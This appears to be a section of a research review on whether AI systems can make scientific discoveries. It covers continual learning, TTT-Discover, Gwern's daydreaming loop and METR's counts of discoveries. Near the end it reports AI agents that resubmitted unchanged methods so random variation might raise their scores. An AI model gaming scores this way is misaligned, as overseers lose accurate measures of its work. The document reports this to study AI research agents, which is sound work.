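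*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on LessWrong, argues that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights, just as no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. The expert has learned new ways of thinking as well as more facts. The author imagines a textbook for a science unlike anything in a model's training data, and is sure that a model with the whole book in its context could not criticise the field and build on it. One reader objected that a system with a database could record and use the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and saw no reason not to call this learning.

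Others think that learning in context is enough. A model reads much faster than a person and can hold hundreds of pages in its context, and developers keep releasing new models trained on more recent text. Together these might provide nearly all the benefits of learning on the job. Some add that important new concepts are rare, so a system that uses existing concepts skilfully could make a lot of progress without learning new ones.

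Nobody has run the textbook experiment at full scale. Talkie, the model trained on text up to 1930, was in a similar position when its builders showed it a few Python programs, and it managed only one-line solutions. But talkie is a weak model, so its failure is little evidence of how the best current models would do.

The evidence on notes is mixed. Chen and colleagues' agents relied entirely on them, since each attempt began with a memory file of what the agent had already tried. When the agents could no longer read one another's results on the forum, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this comes from single runs. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models kept notes on the lessons they had learned from a complex board game but were no better at it after 30 attempts.

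Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured more directly whether earlier findings change a model's predictions. They used AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them with code. A model rates how likely each hypothesis is, from 0 to 1, before and after the test, and a change of at least 0.3 counts as a surprise. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.75 is a surprise. If earlier findings had already raised the first rating to 0.6, the rise to 0.75 would be too small to count.

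In runs of 200 hypotheses, the model was surprised about 85 times on average when it judged each one without notes. It was surprised about 32 times fewer with the 25 most similar earlier findings in its context, and giving it all the earlier findings worked slightly less well. So notes can preserve findings and improve a model's predictions. But each finding was a plain statement about data, and the experiment did not test whether notes would work as well for a new way of describing the data.

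### Changing the weights during a problem

Developers can also let a model learn while it works. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which applies reinforcement learning to a single unsolved problem. In each of 50 rounds, an open model with about 120 billion weights makes 512 attempts, many of them starting from good earlier solutions. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights before the next round. A run costs about $500.

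Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discoverer needs only one excellent answer. Suppose that a safe strategy always scores 0.6, and a risky one scores 1 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.6 and 0.01, so ordinary training favours the safe strategy. TTT-Discover instead raises

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. With β = 20, the safe strategy gets 12 and the risky one about 15.4, so training favours the risky one.

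Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model with fixed weights. The first problem in the table is how evenly the differences between two halves of a list of numbers can be spread. The next two are about constants from a related area of mathematics, and the last involves a program for a graphics processor.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
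|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Running time in microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |

TTT-Discover beat the fixed model on every problem in the table, and its program ran about four times as fast. But the fixed model did not build on its earlier solutions, so some of the difference may come from that rather than from the new weights. On the Erdős problem, the fixed model also beat the earlier record.

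These gains were small steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any candidate that scores higher than the best one known, and the method needs a score that rises gradually. The organisers of the programming competition said the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. The learning also isn't lasting in the sense Wyeth had in mind, because it prepares the model for only one problem.

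Other methods differ in which model they train and where the reward comes from. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests what to change, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) lists several more methods, including TTRL, which rewards the answer that most of the model's own attempts reach. TTRL needs no verifier, but it would penalise a correct idea that the model rarely proposes.

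### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests that language models lack background thinking as well as lasting memory. A model computes only when someone gives it a prompt, whereas people keep thinking when they have no task and can have an idea about something they had stopped working on.

Gwern proposes a loop that would run in the background. A program draws two random items from a store of facts and prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second prompt has a model rate the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go back into the store, where they can be combined with other items, and developers could also train the model on them. A store of 10,000 items has almost 50 million pairs, and each new item adds about 10,000 more. Nearly all the pairs are useless, which makes the loop expensive to run. Gwern's rough upper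 estimate is twenty times the cost of ordinary use.

The programmer Sean Goedecke tried to build this loop. For the first step, he repeatedly asked a model for a fact, but it kept returning facts from the same small set, so he had to collect them by hand, one discipline at a time. The loop then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising, but he abandoned the project. His experience suggests that a model has learned much more than it produces without a specific prompt.

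Gwern wrote the essay before the mathematical results of 2026, to explain why no model had made a genuine breakthrough. A model with fixed weights and no background thinking found the proof of problem 1196 in 80 minutes, so a model doesn't need to update its weights or think in the background to find a valuable new combination. Those abilities may still matter for ideas that have to build on one another for years, as Einstein's did. The loop also resembles AM, which had plenty of combinations to try but no reliable way to tell which were worth pursuing.

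### Choosing what to ask

Neither agent study tested whether a model can find an important question. The original authors wrote the questions for Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and the tests for them. Once these were set, their agents did well without further direction. The 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea were not measurably better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point.

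AutoDiscovery comes closer to a test, because it receives only a dataset and chooses its own questions. It pursues hypotheses that surprise the model. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed some of these surprises. They judged that the system's own earlier findings had already largely implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so the system spent part of its effort on questions it had in effect already answered.

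Agarwal and colleagues first tried to fix this by rewarding only findings that were still surprising in light of earlier ones. This made almost no difference, because the system still picked at random from the hypotheses it had prepared. They then had it skip hypotheses that earlier findings bore on strongly and prefer those least like anything it had tested. The number of findings that were still surprising in light of earlier ones rose by about 31% on average across five datasets. This makes the questions less repetitive, but a hypothesis can count as surprising and still be trivial. Einstein's question in 1907 mattered because its answer would change much of physics, and AutoDiscovery does not measure how much an answer would change.

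### Judging a result without a score

Gwern's loop assumes that good ideas are easier to recognise than to have. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this, as the agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later named. For example, the final automatic review of the tables paper included the objection that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not prove the approach hopeless, which was also Nguyen's main complaint.

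The agents made poor use of this criticism. The reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same experiments. When one lenient reviewing tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight, although their other reviews were much less favourable. The agents had more trouble recognising that a fault was fatal and changing their approach than detecting the fault.

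The study also can't show that the reviewers had good judgement, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. Giving the same reviewers the original authors' papers would be a simple further test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome in research on making AI systems behave as intended. Many tasks in this field have no clear test of success, so a line of research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment, but there is a human precedent in Einstein and Grossmann's near miss, which came from a false assumption. Copies of one language model are likely to share many assumptions.

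Scores don't remove the need for judgement either. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

### Are people and machines discovering more?

If models have become useful for discovery, the total number of discoveries should eventually rise. In an August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR collected records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation to check whether progress had sped up since about January 2026. METR counted all discoveries, whether or not AI contributed.

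The sharpest rise is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers Firefox, Microsoft's products, and two widely used pieces of internet software, cURL and OpenSSL.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

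The records credit AI with finding 15 of the cURL flaws but only about 1% of Microsoft's. Many of those 15 were minor. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly, though attacks can come long after a flaw becomes public.

METR thinks mathematics has probably sped up too, but finds this harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, although more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI also helped to solve three problems from established lists that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician and a Claude model disproved in three or more dimensions. Erdős problems are also being solved more often, but METR had to estimate the dates of the solutions from the years of the papers cited for them. The rate had already risen in 2024,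 and METR can't explain why.

METR looked at seven records of progress in optimisation and found no clear acceleration. The records included the speed of training small AI models, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the number of operations theoretically needed to multiply very large matrices. That number is approximately n raised to some power, where n is the width of the matrix. Mathematicians lowered the best proven power from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010, all proved by humans, have lowered it by only 0.0024.

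METR calls this puzzling, because optimisation problems have clear scores and TTT-Discover had set several records cheaply. It suggests that people may have spent more on the search for vulnerabilities, that models may be better suited to some fields, that companies may keep their improvements secret, or that some fields may have better data. Another possibility is that gains are shrinking in old optimisation problems, even though a clear score makes repeated attempts possible. Large programs contain many separate flaws, and finding one doesn't make the next much harder to find, but each new record has to beat all the earlier ones.

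The note has other weaknesses. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. The note also doesn't include discoveries that companies keep private.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that sounds quite different in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. Most trends in vocabulary, the structure of papers, the variety of topics and the size of research teams continued after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The exceptions included a change in the trend for about a thousand words, with "underscore" surging and "good" declining. Computer science teams in Asia also began to grow faster.

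The two studies are compatible. Bekkerman and colleagues' data ends in 2025, before the mathematical results and most of the rise in reported vulnerabilities. Bekkerman and colleagues also measure how scientists write and work together, not what those scientists find, so a paper with a revolutionary theory could look the same in their data as a routine one. METR counts findings, but a new concept would affect its figures only once the concept helped people solve problems already on a list.
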